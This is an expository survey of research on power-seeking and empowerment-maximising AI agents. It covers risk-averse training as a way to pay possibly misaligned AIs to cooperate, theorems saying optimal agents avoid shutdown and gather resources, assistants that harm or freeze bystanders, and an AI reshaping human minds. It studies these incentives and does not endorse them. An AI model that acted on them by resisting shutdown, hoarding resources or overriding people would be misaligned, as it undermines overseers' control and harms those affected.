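*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes deliberately training AI systems to be cautious about resources, for example to prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, people could pay it a modest amount to cooperate, and it would prefer the payment to a risky attempt at seizing much more.

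A logarithm gives only a weak form of this protection, because the caution fades as the agent gets richer. An agent with utility log₂(1 + x) prefers the certain 40 coins only if it has fewer than 79 coins to begin with. Thornley and MacAskill recommend a different curve, constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−αx)

This utility never exceeds zero, and the agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) sets α at 0.01 per dollar, which makes a 50% chance of winning $100 worth about $38 to the agent, however much money it already has.

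Suppose an agent with 99 coins could try to seize a trillion, but would be left with nothing if it failed. The linear agent tries if its chance of success is better than about one in ten billion. The logarithmic agent needs a chance of 17%, and the agent with constant absolute risk aversion (α = 0.01) needs 63%. Now suppose people offer another 100 coins in return for cooperation. This raises the last agent's threshold to 86%, but the logarithmic agent's only to 19%. To raise the logarithmic agent's threshold to 50%, they would have to give it enough to hold about a million coins.

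Payments of this kind don't help once success is almost certain. The full report, published by the research organisation Forethought, acknowledges that the proposal wouldn't restrain AI systems powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success. The proposal is meant for the less powerful systems that come before them.

The training works better on some models than others. Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of a language model, and trained a second copy to match the first without seeing the description. They tested the models on choices from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) and on altered versions of those choices. On the altered versions, the best of the trained copies of two Qwen models followed the formula 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57%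 for models trained on the original format. On two Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious about gambles it should have accepted.

### Why a logarithmic agent may end up richer

Staking only part of its resources can be the best way for an agent to grow them. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much a gambler should bet in a long series of favourable gambles. Suppose an agent wins 60% of the time, each win pays as much as the stake, and the agent chooses what fraction of its coins to stake in each round.

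A linear agent stakes all its coins every round. This maximizes its expected number of coins, because each bet multiplies the stake by 1.2 on average. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and its chance of having any coins after ten rounds is 0.6%.

A logarithmic agent chooses differently. Its wealth after many rounds is its starting wealth multiplied by one factor per round, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. To have the most bits at the end, it therefore maximises the average logarithm of each round's factor:

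0.6 log₂(1 + f) + 0.4 log₂(1 − f)

where f is the fraction it stakes. (This uses log₂ x instead of log₂(1 + x), which makes almost no difference to an agent with many coins.) The best fraction is 20%, which gives 0.029 bits per round. Kelly noticed that this growth rate is also a channel capacity, in this case the capacity of a binary channel that flips 40% of its symbols.

At 0.029 bits per round, a typical fortune grows by 29 bits in a thousand rounds, to more than 500 million times its original size. In the long run, an agent that stakes any other fixed fraction will almost certainly fall behind.

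If an agent can reinvest what it wins, a shrinking gain makes it more careful about the size of each bet but no less interested in growth. Among many agents with the same opportunities, nearly all of those that value resources linearly would go broke, and those that value them logarithmically would own most of what was left. Where growth carries no risk, a logarithmic agent reinvests everything at the highest rate it can find, provided it looks far enough ahead and doesn't expect to reach a ceiling first.

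### Protection and reserves at the ceiling

Once an agent's empowerment reaches its ceiling, more coins or space add nothing to it. The agent can still lose all of its empowerment through destruction or shutdown, so it still has a reason to protect itself.

Suppose an agent has reached a ceiling of 6.64 bits but has a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the small risk within the horizon itself, its discounted total is

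6.64/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 334 bits

With no danger, the total would be 664 bits. A wall that halves the danger adds 111 bits, as much as the agent gets from almost 17 steps at the ceiling. If each further wall halves the remaining danger, the gains shrink, but the tenth wall still adds 0.64 bits. The agent would keep building until building the next wall lost it more bits than the wall added.

Spare parts are valuable for the same reason. If the agent's only motor has a 10% chance of failing by tomorrow, and the agent can do nothing without it, its expected empowerment tomorrow is 5.98 bits. A spare with the same chance of failing raises this to 6.58 bits, and a second spare adds another 0.06. Neither spare raises the ceiling. Walls and motors require materials, so an agent that doesn't want more options for their own sake may still gather resources to keep the options it has.

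*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses agents that must stop for good once their resources run out, and finds that the need to survive can make them either more cautious or more reckless. A logarithmic agent can show both tendencies. If it must pay 10 coins at the next step to avoid shutdown and has 20, it refuses to bet them all on a fair double-or-nothing coin toss, because paying leaves it with 3.46 bits, while the toss would give an average of 2.48. With 9 coins, it can't pay, so it accepts the toss and gets an average of 1.58 bits instead of zero. A large enough reserve makes such gambles unnecessary, which gives the agent another reason to acquire resources.

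### Indifference is not a wish to stop

If an agent's empowerment is at an exact ceiling, and the agent is perfectly safe and can acquire more without giving anything up, then acquiring more leaves its empowerment unchanged. Maximising empowerment therefore doesn't determine whether it keeps acquiring.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world made of bits to show the difference between having a reason to take something and merely having no reason not to. Their agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip another bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it doesn't care about one region of 100 bits, and at least 100 bits in the regions it does care about are still 0. Every optimal plan then burns all of the first region's bits, or all but one. If only five bits in the regions it cares about are 0, burning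 five is enough to turn them all into 1s, and the agent can burn or leave the other 95 without affecting its score.

A programmer could tell the agent to do nothing when its options tie, but agents usually estimate empowerment with a learned model, and a small error in the estimate can break the tie. An agent that slightly overestimates the value of another room full of coins will go and get them. A small penalty per coin is a more robust remedy, because it gives the agent a reason to stop as long as the penalty outweighs the error.

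### What theorems about power add

The best-known mathematical work on power-seeking concerns agents with unknown goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from there. Subtracting R(s) from V(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state. If the rewards of different states are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent can go straight to any of k states and stay there, its power is k/(k + 1). Its power is 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 0.99 with 99.

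Power in this sense has a ceiling of 1 and levels off much faster than empowerment. Going from 1,000 options to 2,000 adds one bit to empowerment but only 0.0005 to power. The main theorems still hold because they concern only which of two actions is better, not by how much. They apply, under certain conditions, when one action leads to a larger set of options that includes a relabelled copy of the other action's set. For any reward function, the action leading to the larger set is then better under at least as many reassignments of the rewards among the states as the other action is.

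Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they treat as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could settle in 999 other states, and the rewards of all thousand are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, shutdown has the highest reward in only one case in a thousand. Shutdown would reduce the agent's reward by about half a unit per step on average, whereas losing one of the thousand options would reduce it by about a millionth. Like an empowerment maximiser near its ceiling, the agent has much more reason to avoid shutdown than to add options.

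The theorems don't show how much an agent would acquire. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour. One move keeps three final states open, and another keeps only two of them. The first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is best for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. An empowerment maximiser with a long enough horizon would always choose the first, because it values options for their own sake.

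Turner and colleagues consider their own measure better than empowerment for such problems. Empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon, and in one of their examples it keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. It can also be equal in two states when one gives more control over what happens along the way. They suggest that counting whole trajectories, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' later definition does, might fix this.

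### Several senses of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with more general goals and decisions. He describes a situation by the set of lotteries it offers, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. He then compares situations in four ways:

- One situation offers every lottery that the other does, and more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely to prefer it.
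- One situation extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction. Almost any agent with goals then prefers it.
- One situation offers every lottery that the other does, and more, but only after relabelling the outcomes. A random agent is at least as likely to choose it.
- One situation extends the other's set in every direction after relabelling. A random agent is more likely to choose it.

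Money, energy and computing power come closest to the case in which the set grows in every direction, though Tarsney calls this a considerable idealisation. Under that idealisation, an agent would prefer more of these resources and would accept some loss or risk to get them. Tarsney doesn't estimate how much, and he leaves the question of when agents would sacrifice a lot for a small chance of power to future research.

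Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first situation, while an agent that likes only one prefers the second. An empowerment maximiser has no favourite outcomes and always prefers the first, where its empowerment is 0.42 bits rather than 0.21. So if we know that an agent maximises empowerment, we can predict choices that the general theory leaves open.

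Tarsney finds the theory most predictive for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An empowerment maximiser that can sense every outcome has maximum empowerment once it has absolute power. It would then have no reason to acquire more options, but only because it could already bring about any outcome.

### How much power?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that an agent may pursue power without pursuing enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want to be paid, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument that AI systems will disempower humanity has to show that they would seek that much power, and he finds that the leading arguments don't.

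He argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems support claims about avoiding shutdown, but that the step from there to taking over resources is a conjecture. He adds that disempowering people might even close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If we predicted behavior by counting options, we would expect most agents to go there and spend their time on something like counting sheep. If defenders of the theorems reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, they give up the counting method that made shutdown look unattractive.

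His remaining criticism is that reassigning rewards at random reveals little about an agent whose goals come from training. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They agree that designers try to choose good reward functions, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney accepts that AI systems may have values that make them averse to power, and claims only that power is a useful means for agents whose goals are unknown.

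The point about random goals mostly doesn't apply to an empowerment maximiser, because we know its goal is to have options. Dreamland becomes more plausible, because if the agent can tell Dreamland's states apart and move freely among them, they count fully toward its empowerment, and it may prefer them to a smaller real world. But if Dreamland runs on memory cells, more cells would mean more states, so an agent that could acquire cells before entering would have a reason to do so.

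The logarithm alone doesn't answer Thorstad's question about degree. People decline to rob banks partly because they care about others and the law. An agent that maximised only empowerment would have no such concerns, so how much it acquired would depend on what it had to give up, the risks it faced and the ceiling on its empowerment.

### Power-seeking as a direct consequence

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), who also proposed the cost-constrained empowerment curve, argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that power-seeking can be a direct consequence of maximising empowerment, and not only a means to future reward. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent that maximises only that reward might be indifferent, while an empowerment maximiser prefers the region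 where it has more control.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of empowerment. It shows only which region the agent prefers, not how much reward the agent would give up to enter the region where it has more control, or whether it would then look for a third region.

Their mathematical result is instead about how an estimate of empowerment changes as an agent learns. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. The estimate, called variational empowerment, can't exceed the true value. For Self-AIXI, it equals true empowerment minus a measure of how far the agent's behaviour is from optimal. As the agent learns, this gap closes and the estimate rises.

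An agent's estimate of its empowerment can rise without the agent acquiring anything. Suppose an agent in a closed room has 6.64 bits of true empowerment, and its variational estimate is 2 bits lower, at 4.64. If learning closes the gap, the estimate rises to 6.64 bits, but the room is the same size and the agent owns no more than before. Hayashi and Takahashi present the work as mainly conceptual, with no experiments and with assumptions such as unlimited computing power. Their equations describe an agent learning to use the control it has, so they neither predict hoarding nor rule it out.

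## What happens when several agents share the resources?

When several agents want the same coins, switches or floor space, the value of a resource to one agent also depends on what the others hold and what they can do with it.

Philippe Capdepuy, working with Polani and Nehaniv, studied empowerment maximisers that share an environment. In some environments, one agent's empowerment can rise only if another's falls, while in others all the agents' empowerment can rise together.

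An agent that acquires resources can lower or raise another agent's empowerment. If two agents divide 100 switches between them and only a switch's owner can set it, each switch that one agent takes from the other adds one bit to its own empowerment and removes one bit from the other's. If the two agents are instead in separate closed rooms of 100 cells each, with a locked door between the rooms, opening the door gives each agent access to 200 cells. Both then go from 6.64 to 7.64 bits as long as neither gets in the other's way, even if the agent that opened the door did so only to increase its own empowerment.

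### Rivals who can block or take

Suppose two agents hold 1,000 coins each, and whichever has more controls a machine with 1,000 settings. For an agent with no rival, the 1,001st coin adds 0.0014 bits. Here it also gives the agent control of the machine, which adds almost 10 bits. The rival then needs two more coins to take the machine back, so neither agent reaches a point where another coin hardly matters.

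The effect is weaker if a small lead doesn't decide who controls the machine. If each agent's chance of controlling the machine equals its share of all the coins, one more coin adds only about 0.0025 bits through the machine, and this gain shrinks as both agents get richer.

Theft can also keep the marginal gain high. If a rival is about to take 1,000 coins, or everything if the agent has fewer, the agent's first 1,000 coins add nothing and the 1,001st adds a full bit. The steep start of the logarithmic curve moves from the first coin to the 1,001st. A rival that takes half of whatever the agent holds has almost no such effect, because halving a large pile removes about one bit whatever its size.

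A rival can give an agent a reason to acquire things that are otherwise useless to it. Suppose an agent has reached its ceiling of 6.64 bits in a closed room that contains a padlock. If a rival would have a 10% chance of using the padlock to trap the agent in a single cell, taking it first protects 0.66 bits of expected empowerment. Without a rival, the agent would only need to guard against accidents.

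### An assistant that adds up people's empowerment

A designer could instead build an assistant that maximises the total empowerment of the people it serves. If one person has 99 coins and another has none, and both can only count their coins, the total is log₂ 100 + log₂ 1 = 6.64 bits. Moving ten coins from the first person to the second changes it to

log₂ 90 + log₂ 11 = 9.95 bits

The richer person loses 0.15 bits and the poorer one gains 3.46. The assistant would keep moving coins until the two people had 50 and 49.

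This equalising effect depends on the resource, as the next table shows for the same 99 units.

| What the two people hold | 99 and 0 (total bits) | 89 and 10 (total bits) | 50 and 49 (total bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of one kind | 6.64 | 9.95 | 11.32 |
| Coins to spend on 100 kinds of goods | 195 | 230 | 266 |
| Independent switches | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Distinct objects in any order | 518 | 474 | 423 |

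Empowerment grows linearly with the number of switches a person has, so the assistant has no reason to prefer one division of switches over another. If the resource is objects that people can put in order, each additional object adds more empowerment than the one before, so the assistant would take the last objects from the person with ten and give them to the person with 89.

The total also depends on how many people the assistant counts. Ninety-nine coins give one person 6.64 bits, but if 99 people have one coin each, they get one bit each, or 99 bits in total. An assistant that could influence the size of the population would therefore have a reason to prefer many people with one coin each to a few people with more.

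### Cannell's proposal

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of human values. He starts from Omohundro's premise that more power helps with nearly all long-term goals. People don't know what they will want in a thousand years, but they will probably be glad to have more options.

Cannell argues that a selfish AI and an altruistic one work in almost the same way. Both predict possible futures, find a particular agent in each one and estimate how empowered that agent is, but the selfish AI does this for itself and the altruistic AI does it for people. He concludes that most technical objections to a human-empowering AI apply equally to a selfish one, so anyone who fears a selfish AI should take a human-empowering one seriously.

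His main evidence is an experiment by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, in which an assistant helped another agent by keeping that agent's options open, without knowing its reward. The assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way so that the agent could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. When the assistant planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent would have had fewer options inside.

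Cannell accepts that an altruistic AI would begin by gathering power for itself, since it needs power to help anyone. He considers this bad news, because people could not easily tell from an AI's early behaviour whether it was altruistic or selfish. He suggests studying its internal workings and testing it in a simulated world. Even if his proposal works, it doesn't prevent an AI from acquiring resources at the start.

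Cannell also points out a flaw in the usual definition of empowerment as channel capacity. Some sequence of characters that a person could type today would give them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts every possible sequence, including those nobody could work out, so it treats this money as just as available as the person's own savings. A program that used the definition literally might have little reason to earn money. Cannell expects capable agents to use an estimate that counts only actions they could realistically find.

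One commenter on the post doubted that an AI would acquire a robust concept of empowerment. The commenter didn't know how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and thought that an AI that had learned the concept from everyday examples would be just as lost in unfamiliar situations. Training might also produce a different motive, such as the wish to relieve one's own distress at another person's helplessness. Someone with that motive can help, but can also look away or stop caring about the person.

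The commenter also pointed out that an AI might increase a person's later empowerment either by gathering resources for them or by brainwashing them to be hungrier for power. The commenter didn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell replied that a highly capable AI could create wealth more effectively than a brainwashed human could. But he also writes that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the AI would then seek to change them. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. The commenter objected that the values most likely to be lost through these changes are the ones that decide whether the future is worth having.

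Cannell's fallback is to use learned human values for the near future and empowerment for the distant future. This gives up some of the simplicity that made the proposal attractive.

### People outside the total

An assistant that serves one person may unintentionally harm someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens in simulated 5-by-5 grids, each with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached, and boxes could block their way.

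Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach a goal that the assistant inferred. Neither assistant's objective included the bystander. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over the episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

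| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities didn't always increase the harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to empower the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest that the 96% arises because the goal-inferring assistant may treat the bystander's movements as interference and freeze the bystander to prevent it. The other assistant has less reason to do this because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

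Some of the harm came from inaction. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box, so the percentages partly measure the loss of accidental help. The empowerment estimate is also narrow, because it measures only how much an agent's first move reveals about its position three steps later, with all other moves random.

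The logarithm can't protect a person whose empowerment isn't part of the objective. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment would accept a gain of 0.01 bits for the user even if the bystander lost everything.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, in 110 layouts where agents had to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these layouts, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. Maximising their combined empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across the 106, the bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer.

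### Protecting the person with least

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a different total that gives most weight to the people with the least power. They begin with the goals a person might have. For each goal g, the robot estimates V(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, allowing for mistakes, habits and limited information. The person's power in bits is

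W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, which is the same as their empowerment if the goals are the only outcomes.

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can bring about reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, the person can achieve each result with a probability of 1/2. The squares of these four probabilities add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

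Heitzig and Potham (2025) called their choice of the logarithm somewhat arbitrary, though it conveniently makes a fully rational person's power additive across independent activities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead derives the logarithm from axioms, one of which requires this additivity.

Because the measure allows for mistakes, it can also limit how many options are worth providing. In one of their models, a person with k options picks the intended one with probability

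e^β/(e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 5, the person's power peaks at about 5.2 bits with 147 options and falls to 4.1 bits with a thousand. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many options as it could, while one that used this measure would stop at about 147. This ceiling comes from the person's limited ability to choose, and the logarithm alone would not produce it.

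To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham give the robot the reward

U = −(Σ 2^(−W))^η

where the sum runs over people and η is slightly greater than 1. Each person adds a shortfall of 2^(−W) to the sum, which is 1 for someone with 0 bits, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/4 for someone with 2 bits. An extra bit therefore does most good for the person who has least. The exponent η makes the robot prefer steady power over time to a low level now and a high one later.

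The formula also protects a person's last choice between two options. Taking that choice away increases the total shortfall by 1/2. Another person who already has at least 1 bit has a shortfall of at most 1/2, and no finite amount of power removes all of it, so no gain for that person can make up for the loss. Gains for two such people could, but a designer can strengthen the protection by replacing 2^(−W) with 2^(−ξW) and choosing ξ > 1. With ξ = 3, gains for seven other people with 1 bit each would not be enough, however large they were.

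This changes the result for switches. If ten of one person's 99 switches go to somebody who has none, the plain total stays at 99 bits, but the total shortfall falls from 1 to about 0.001. Heitzig and Potham think money may work like the switches, because people can pay others to make independent choices on their behalf. Their robot would therefore share money even if money's value in bits rose linearly with the amount.

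The robot would concentrate a resource only if returns rose steeply enough. With three books to divide between two people, for example, it would give all three to one person, because nobody can rearrange a single book. With four books, it would give each person two.

The reward U can never rise above zero, but the drive of Heitzig and Potham's robot to empower a person does not decline as that person gains power. A person's eleventh bit reduces their shortfall by only 0.0005, but the robot chooses between actions by comparing the ratio of their expected shortfalls, not the difference. With the settings from their experiment, and only one person to serve, it is about 45 times as likely to choose an action that permanently gives the person an extra bit as one that leaves their power unchanged. This factor is the same for the second bit and the hundredth.

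### The boxes of switches

A robot whose only goal is to empower a human may end up with more power than the human. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a series of boxes that only the robot can open. Each box contains switches that control separate aspects of the world. The human can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches, and only the robot can read the rest.

The robot opens a box, hands over the switches whose labels the human can read, and moves on to the next box. It keeps the others, because they are useless to the human and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches and the human can read four of the labels, after a hundred boxes the human has 400 switches and the robot has 600.

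The robot doesn't value its 600 switches and has no reason to use them unless the next box opens only after someone has flipped all the switches left over from the last one. In that case, the robot flips them itself. In a more dangerous version, some switches destroy the world. Heitzig and Potham make their robot choose somewhat randomly, to limit the damage if their measure of power turns out to be wrong, so it might flip a destructive switch by mistake. If later boxes contain a growing share of these switches, the expected loss from opening another box eventually outweighs the gain, and the robot's best choice is to stop.

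A real robot could accumulate power in the same way through research, if it made discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham note that people may disagree about whether this is a problem when the human is gaining power too. But the example shows that the shape of the human's empowerment curve doesn't directly limit how many switches the robot holds, because the robot's objective doesn't include its own stock of switches.

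### Power over things nobody needs

An assistant can also raise a person's empowerment with resources that don't help the person do anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot chooses between two interfaces for a human with four possible goals. One interface lets the human reach any of the goals, while the other blocks all four but gives the human a board of seven switches.

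At each of three steps, the human can flip one of the seven switches or wait, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits. With the first interface, the human can set off for one of four goals at any of the three steps, or never set off, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would choose the board, leaving the human unable to reach any goal.

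If the robot can also buy more switches, it has a reason to spend resources on the board. Eight more switches would raise the human's empowerment from 9 to 12 bits, while eight more reachable goals on the first interface would add only 1.5 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board's advantage grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases. The robot could therefore keep acquiring materials for the board indefinitely without making any of the human's goals easier to reach.

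They also consider rewarding the robot for how much the human's trajectory reveals about which goal the human is pursuing. The board would then score zero, but this reward has a different fault, which is that it doesn't measure whether the human achieves the goal. Suppose an interface delivers what the human wants 90% of the time. If it is rewired to swap the results of two goals, an observer can still infer the goal just as well, although the human now never gets what they want.

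A measure of how many goals the human can reach, like Heitzig and Potham's, avoids both faults in these examples, but its result depends on the list of possible goals. To avoid writing such a list, Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. Every pattern on the board would then count as something the human might want, and the robot would again have a reason to buy more switches.

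## What do agents trained to maximise empowerment collect?

The robot that buys switches indefinitely is hypothetical. Researchers have built empowerment-maximising agents that can pick things up, but the early ones could hold very little.

### One block and one key

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and colleagues put agents into a three-dimensional world of earth blocks modelled on Minecraft. Each agent had 12 actions: four moves, reaching into any of the six neighbouring cells, doing nothing, and destroying whatever it was carrying. An agent could carry only one block at a time. Reaching into a cell picked up the block there if the agent's hands were empty, or put down the block it was carrying if the cell was empty.

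To estimate an agent's empowerment, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions and took the logarithm of the number of different positions the agent ended up in. The arrangement of the blocks didn't count as part of the outcome. The agent then took the action that led to the highest estimate.

The first world was three cells wide, three deep and eight high, with earth in the bottom five layers. Salge and colleagues gave the same controller three different bodies and let each agent take 1,000 actions. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug down and used the earth to build staircases that reached the upper levels. An agent that could fly dug out blocks and destroyed them, because they only got in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have got out of a hole.

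So whether a block was a resource depended on the agent's body. Only the agent's position counted, so a block was worth having if it helped the agent get somewhere. The flying agent started with more earth than it could use. The world had 72 cells, so empowerment could not exceed 6.17 bits for any of the three agents.

In a second world, a stream of deadly lava separated the climbing agent from a larger area. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and walked across. It planned only one step ahead, but Salge and colleagues explain that holding the block already gave it more options, so each step towards the bridge seemed to raise its empowerment. In a third world, where the lava spread, the agents built islands, dug caves or dammed the flow, and none died in about 50 runs. They gathered blocks to use them, but could hold only one at a time, so they could not build up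 a stock.

In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), an agent collected a key in a world of two rooms with a locked door between them. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then highest near the door. In other experiments, agents laid bricks to hold back lava, and empowerment was high near boxes that the agent could push. Later work often cites the paper for the idea that empowerment maximisers gather resources, but none of these experiments measured stockpiling.

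Mohamed and Rezende's main advance was a method that avoids trying every action sequence. They trained one neural network to propose sequences of five actions and another, the decoder, to guess the sequence from images of the world before and after. The decoder can guess well only if the actions have a recognisable effect on the world, so its success gives a lower bound on the information that the actions carry. In small worlds, this estimate was highest in the same places as the exact value. Nearly all later methods that learn empowerment from experience rely on some version of this guessing task, including the one used in the largest experiment so far.

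### One policy to gather, another to spend

Ji and colleagues published that experiment in October 2026. They trained two policies together to make empowerment usable in worlds far too large for exact calculation.

The first policy runs a skill, specified by a vector (in Crafter, a random list of 16 numbers), until the episode ends. A classifier compares the state in which the skill began with a later state and scores how well different skill vectors would explain the change. The policy gets a high reward when the later state clearly indicates which skill it is running. Averaged over many skills, this reward estimates how many distinguishable things the agent can do from the starting state.

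The second policy, the seeking policy, looks for good starting states. At each step, its reward is the empowerment of its current state, estimated from eight randomly chosen skills. In each Crafter episode, it controls the agent for the first 100 steps, and then the program picks a skill and runs it for up to 900 more, so the skills are trained from the states that the seeking policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies from the same starting state, without the switch, the seeking policy no longer reliably found empowered states.

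Three simpler worlds illustrate the division of labour between the seeking policy and the skills. In two of them, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", was in a closed arena with a ball. When the outcome included all 42 measurements of the ant and the ball, the seeking policy moved the ant to the middle of the arena and kept it there. When the outcome included only the position of the ball, the seeking policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick the ball in different directions. In the third world, the seeking policy moved a robotic gripper behind three cubes and held it there, and the skills then made it knock the cubes about.

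Both ant worlds have the same arena, which makes them useful to compare. Ji and colleagues changed what the agent went to by changing what counted as an outcome. They also rebuilt Mohamed and Rezende's method for these worlds, but its training was unstable and its agents barely moved.

### Wood, tools and shelter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in which a player forages, mines, makes tools and fights off monsters. Ji and colleagues used a fast version with 17 actions. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but the agents received no reward for them. The researchers calculated empowerment using the agent's inventory, a list of 12 numbers, as the outcome. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent trained to maximise control over its health would also learn to damage it.

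After a billion steps of training, the agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier method that explored without external rewards reached about 5.5 in the same number of steps. This comparison slightly favours the new method, because the billion steps exclude the extra simulated steps used to train its classifier, about 0.9 for each step counted.

Both policies contributed to the achievements. In one episode that Ji and colleagues trace, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that state, different skills made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy. The seeking policy had gathered materials and tools that the skills could then use.

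The agents also collected saplings, dodged and killed zombies and skeletons, and early in training built a "house" of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. The detailed examples come from single training runs, though pictures from the other four runs also show agents modifying their surroundings. Agents rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting, so the crafting was not just a by-product of survival.

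These results fit the prediction that empowerment maximisers acquire things. But an achievement only requires doing something once, so an agent that picks up one piece of wood gets the same credit as one that collects wood for the rest of the episode. The score of 7 to 8 measures how many different things the agents did, and an agent could reach it with a very small stock of resources.

### What counting the inventory builds in

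Defining the outcome as the inventory gives the agent an incentive to collect items from the start. Under this definition, an agent that could go anywhere on the map but never change its inventory would have zero empowerment. Wood raises empowerment because the agent can keep it or turn it into a table, a pickaxe or a sword, and each choice leaves a different inventory. The ant experiments suggest that an agent whose outcome was its position would value wood only if wood helped it get around. Ji and colleagues report no Crafter run with such an outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the agent collects items because of a general tendency or because of how the outcome was defined.

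The inventory also has a ceiling. If the game lets a player hold at most c of each item, there are (c + 1)¹² possible inventories, so empowerment can't exceed

12 log₂(c + 1)

With a limit of nine per item, the ceiling is 39.9 bits, or a trillion possible inventories. Raising the limit to 99 exactly doubles the ceiling, to 79.7 bits. No agent could reach all of these inventories in one episode, because some items are much harder to get than others.

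A limit on each item can also make an agent stop before its stock is full. Suppose it can hold up to nine pieces of wood and has time to gain or use up at most three before the skill ends. If it starts with none, it can finish with zero to three pieces, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. If it starts with five, it can finish with two to eight, which gives 2.81 bits. If it starts with nine, it can only finish with six to nine, which gives 2 bits again.

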